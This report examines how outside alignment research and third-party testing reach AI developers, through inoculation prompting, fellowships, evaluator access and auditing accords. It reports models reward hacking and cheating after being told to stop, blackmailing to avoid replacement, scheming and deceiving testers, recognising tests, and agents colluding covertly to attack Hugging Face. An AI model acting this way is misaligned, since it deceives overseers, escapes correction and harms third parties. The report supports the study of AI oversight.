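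Anthropic says it has used inoculation prompting in many of its coding environments, including those most prone to reward hacking, since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The method uses instructions that present reward hacking as acceptable in that environment. In Anthropic's experiments, this reduced misalignment beyond reward hacking by 75–90%, even though the model kept hacking almost all the time. Claude Opus 4.5 still cheated in 55% of cases when given programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and in 35% when told not to.

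Anthropic used inoculation prompting in Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, five months before either of the two papers it cites for the method came out. It can't have first learned of the method from those papers, unless the researchers shared their ideas privately. A possible earlier source is Betley and colleagues' classroom experiment, which showed in February 2025 that the stated reason for a bad example changes what a model learns from it, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic got the idea there. Outsiders did contribute the name, which Wichers and colleagues credit to Tan's group, and much of the evidence about when the method works.

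### Methods without a known user

There is no public evidence that any developer has used logical induction, or any other result of MIRI's HRAD programme, to train, test or deploy a released model. Soares had not expected machine-learning researchers to use logical induction. However, at least one developer has adopted a term from MIRI, whose researchers introduced corrigibility to the field as a formal problem. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as "comparatively less corrigible" than two other Anthropic models because it went on cheating in a test after being told to stop. Soares hoped for this kind of influence, but Anthropic measured the behaviour by counting how often the model cheated, which did not require MIRI's mathematics.

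Outside work that is closer to machine learning has also gone unused. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system does not know what its user wants and has to work it out from the user's behaviour. They later showed that such a system can have a reason to let people switch it off, because the fact that they want to is evidence that it is making a mistake. Researchers have cited the idea widely, but no developer is publicly known to have trained a leading language model this way. Doing so would require a different training setup and, unlike DPO, offers no obvious saving.

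Some newer proposals also require more work from developers than inoculation prompting does. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests that, because flawed training may give a model bad motives, developers should choose which ones it develops. They would try to make reward hacking develop into a harmless desire for reward rather than something worse, such as a desire for long-term power. A company using this idea would have to design a motive and check that the model had acquired it, whereas inoculation prompting takes a sentence in a prompt.

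### How outside work reaches developers

Publication is the simplest way for an outside method to reach developers, and it was enough for DPO. Many experiments also require access to a developer's models. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through a service that OpenAI sells to any customer, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. Outsiders thus used a commercial product to find a flaw that OpenAI's own researchers then studied.

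Joint work, such as Apollo Research's study with OpenAI, gives outsiders closer contact with a company's staff. Developers also fund outside research through grants and fellowships. Three of the largest programmes differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Programme | Size | Who chooses the topics | Results used with a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | $10 million | OpenAI named its preferred directions and applicants proposed projects | None known |
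| Anthropic Fellows Program (since 2025) | More than 200 fellows so far | Anthropic mentors propose projects, which fellows choose and shape | A defence against jailbreaks; Petri, a testing tool |
| The Alignment Project (since 2025) | £27 million for about 60 projects | Applicants propose projects and the UK AI Security Institute selects them with expert reviewers | None known |

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academics, nonprofits and individuals between $100,000 and $2 million each, with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as a partner. OpenAI was especially interested in how weak supervisors could control stronger models and how AI systems could help people check other AI systems. About five months after announcing the grants, it dissolved the team that had set them up, and Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic. By then, the people at OpenAI most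 likely to use the grantees' work had gone. OpenAI has since started a smaller programme, the Safety Fellowship, whose first cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get mentors and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic planned its own fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now pays fellows $3,850 a week (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*) and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the programme and more than 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Hiring may be the most effective of these routes, since a new employee brings unwritten knowledge and can argue for a method when the company plans its next model. It is also the hardest to trace, because anything the person does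 afterwards counts as the company's own work.

The Alignment Project is the most open of the three. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached the second stage. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford group is working on a different way to adjust a network during training, meant to make the outcome more predictable. Like MIRI's proposed replacement for gradient descent, this would change the core of a developer's training process, but the group will also test whether it can speed up training. If it can, developers would have a commercial reason to try it.

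The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project announced its first grants only in February 2026, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of results in released models. The UK government expected a second round at the time, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Does work that a developer pays for count as outside work?

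OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. The company said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence which projects were selected. It wanted to support ideas that might not fit any one organization's plans, and research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. Dewey had taken HRAD seriously partly for the same reason. Research funded on these terms is still outside work, because the researchers propose the questions and a government body chooses which projects to fund.

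Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and its staff propose projects that fit the company's priorities, so the fellows don't count as an outside organization here, even though most were not employees when they did the work. A researcher who wanted to continue HRAD would probably not find a mentor there.

The same closeness helps explain why the fellowship has the best record of getting its work used. Anthropic credits a fellow with a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) based on only a handful of examples. It calls the method a key component of the protections for its more capable models. Fellows also worked on Petri, an automated tool that tests how models behave in simulated conversations. Anthropic used Petri to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with other companies' models, and the UK AI Security Institute built its own tests of Claude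 on top of it.

Fellows' findings can affect training too. In one project, they placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where some used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic later wrote that this behaviour was among the problems that convinced it to improve its safety training after Claude 4. But Anthropic's own assessment of Claude 4 had also found the behaviour, so the fellows' project was not its only evidence of the problem.

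### Would developers have found the methods anyway?

An outside method makes a difference only if the developer would otherwise have done without it or found it later. The difference was probably small for sparse autoencoders and inoculation prompting. Anthropic published its work on sparse autoencoders within weeks of an outside group, and it was using inoculation prompting before the outside papers appeared. When several groups reach an idea within months of each other, earlier work has usually made it an obvious next step, and a large company is well placed to take that step.

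Outsiders probably made more difference with DPO and emergent misalignment. Developers had been using RLHF for years, and had a strong commercial reason to make it cheaper, before the Stanford researchers published DPO, a simpler method. OpenAI sold the service that Betley and colleagues used and could have run their experiment at any time, but it had not published the result. Both cases are uncertain because companies do not publish everything they know, and someone at a developer might have made either discovery a year later.

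Developers are also beginning to automate the search for methods. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to correct alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic's staff prepared for release. It mostly refined already published methods. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of its proposals were versions of one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

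A developer with such a tool needs less outside help to improve a known method. It can also try many more published ideas than its staff would have time for, including some that nobody at the company would have pushed for. This favours outside researchers whose published ideas a machine can test within a few days, which has never been possible with MIRI's theory.

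## Outside testers inside AI companies

Outsiders also reach developers by testing their models. A company adopts the testers' work only if it takes up something they propose, such as a training method or a rule for deciding when a model is safe to release. Giving testers access is not enough, because the company can read their findings and change nothing, or fix a flaw they report without using their methods.

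Four organizations do much of this work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what AI agents can do without human help and whether they could escape control. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive the people in charge of them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that concentrate on national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

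### The terms of a test

Testers have to know which version of the model they have, since an early version may behave differently from the one the company sells. They may also need a version without the usual refusals. If a model won't discuss viruses, testers learn little about what information it could provide. They also need enough time, because a short test that finds no dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

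Leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies usually show customers only a summary. With the full text, testers can sometimes tell whether a model failed at a task or recognized the test and held back. Internal records can also help, for example by showing whether the company trained the model on similar tests. The testers and the company also have to agree on who controls publication and whether to delay the model's release until the results are ready.

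These terms vary from project to project, even for the same tester. The table gives one example for each.

| Tester | What it tested | Time | What it could see | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5, before its release in August 2025 | About four weeks | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions about its training | METR, after OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
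| Apollo Research | Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than two weeks before the release in February 2026 | Enough to see that the model often recognized tests | Anthropic, in its system card |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Several months from May 2025 | Versions without safeguards, and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | OpenAI, in a summary |
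| CAISI | ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | Early access in 2025, then tests of the released product | How OpenAI had built the system | OpenAI, in a summary |

None of the four can delay a release. A tester can decline to give a formal assessment when the terms are too restrictive, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model recognized tests so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without many more experiments. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision and released the model.

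### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack gave outsiders access to much more material, but under tighter restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The attack led OpenAI to pause training.

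OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but the three investigators spent six days there in all. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and it excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the visit. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the unedited reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them 30 in the public one.

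METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers learn whether the investigators objected to a cut, even if they can't learn what was removed.

In a more troubling footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Anyone who needs a company's permission to return faces the same pressure, though few testers are so open about it.

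OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR has since asked for more access in serious cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without the training data, investigators can describe what the agents did and quote their reasoning, but they can't establish which part of the training caused the behaviour.

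In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI has since said it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

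### When developers act on the findings

Developers act fastest on security flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic restructured part of its defences in response to a jailbreak that government testers found. Each repair protected the product without reducing its performance much, so these cases are weak evidence of how companies would treat a finding whose fix made the product perform noticeably worse.

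In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had seen similar problems itself and largely corrected them before releasing the final model. Apollo's advice therefore agreed with what Anthropic already wanted to do, so we don't know what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

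Apollo also worked with OpenAI in 2025 on a study of training models against covert behaviour, meaning actions a model hides from the people it works for. In such a project, the tester helps study a remedy as well as find the problem.

### The policy that METR's predecessor proposed

The clearest case of a developer adopting a tester's proposal is the responsible scaling policy. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, and its evaluation team, which later became METR, proposed these policies in 2023. Under such a policy, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, and tests its models for these abilities as they improve. If a model comes too close to the limit, the company strengthens its protections before going further, and stops if it can't.

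Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and credited the team's help. Under that policy, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger security and stricter filters, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year of Anthropic's first one, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

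The idea spread further than any alignment technique from an outside organization, but its most demanding part did not last. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate protections in advance. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The competitive pressure Christiano had described thus weakened a policy that his own organization had helped design. METR could persuade companies to put the promise in writing but could not enforce it.

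The policies also give outsiders a limited role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of Anthropic's policy at 50% for third-party replication. Anthropic had promised to publish key materials from its evaluations, but nothing required outsiders to repeat the tests.

### Auditors by December 31

Six developers promised more on September 29, 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports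 and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates is also awkward, since the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. For the board review, the companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

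A separate US arrangement, also voluntary, gives the government early access to new models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks companies for up to 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter urging Trump to release the rules for these reviews, which were confidential at the time.

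The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires its signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or that they were unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The requirement is in the code's safety chapter, which the European Commission says applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

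The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The act requires these companies to evaluate their models and try to provoke failures, but it does not require them to use outside testers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the act in another way. The first exemption could matter a great deal for signatories, because developers often release models that differ only slightly from the previous one, and these small changes can add up to a large one without a new outside test.

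### Developers choose their testers

Critics object that testing is not independent when the company selects the testers, sets their terms and can decline to invite them back. Recent negotiations support this objection. In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Yet people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

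Companies have a legitimate reason to guard details of how they train their models, since an evaluator who knows them could be valuable to a rival. But evaluators often need the same details to judge a model's risks. A ban on working at two companies at once would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies, and would make each evaluator more dependent on a single client.

Publication somewhat limits the developer's power. Anthropic could not easily have ignored Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 after publishing it, and METR's statement on redactions would have embarrassed OpenAI if it had recorded a serious dispute. Once a test is under way, a company that suppresses the result risks its reputation. Publication does much less to limit the choices a company makes before the test. Readers of METR's report on the Hugging Face hack can see that OpenAI excluded its training incidents,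 but not what METR would have found in them.

Law could govern those earlier choices, though current law mostly doesn't. The EU's code requires an outside evaluation but lets the company appoint the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would have both sides agree before a review begins that evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior staff doing similar work. The company then couldn't restrict evaluators once they found something worrying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced in July 2026. The bill's full name includes independent evaluation, but it is only a proposal.

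Governments could also do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that, with only about five leading developers, this might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. Government testers wouldn't need the companies' goodwill, but they would still be exposed to political pressure. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had CAISI officials answering informally to a White House office.
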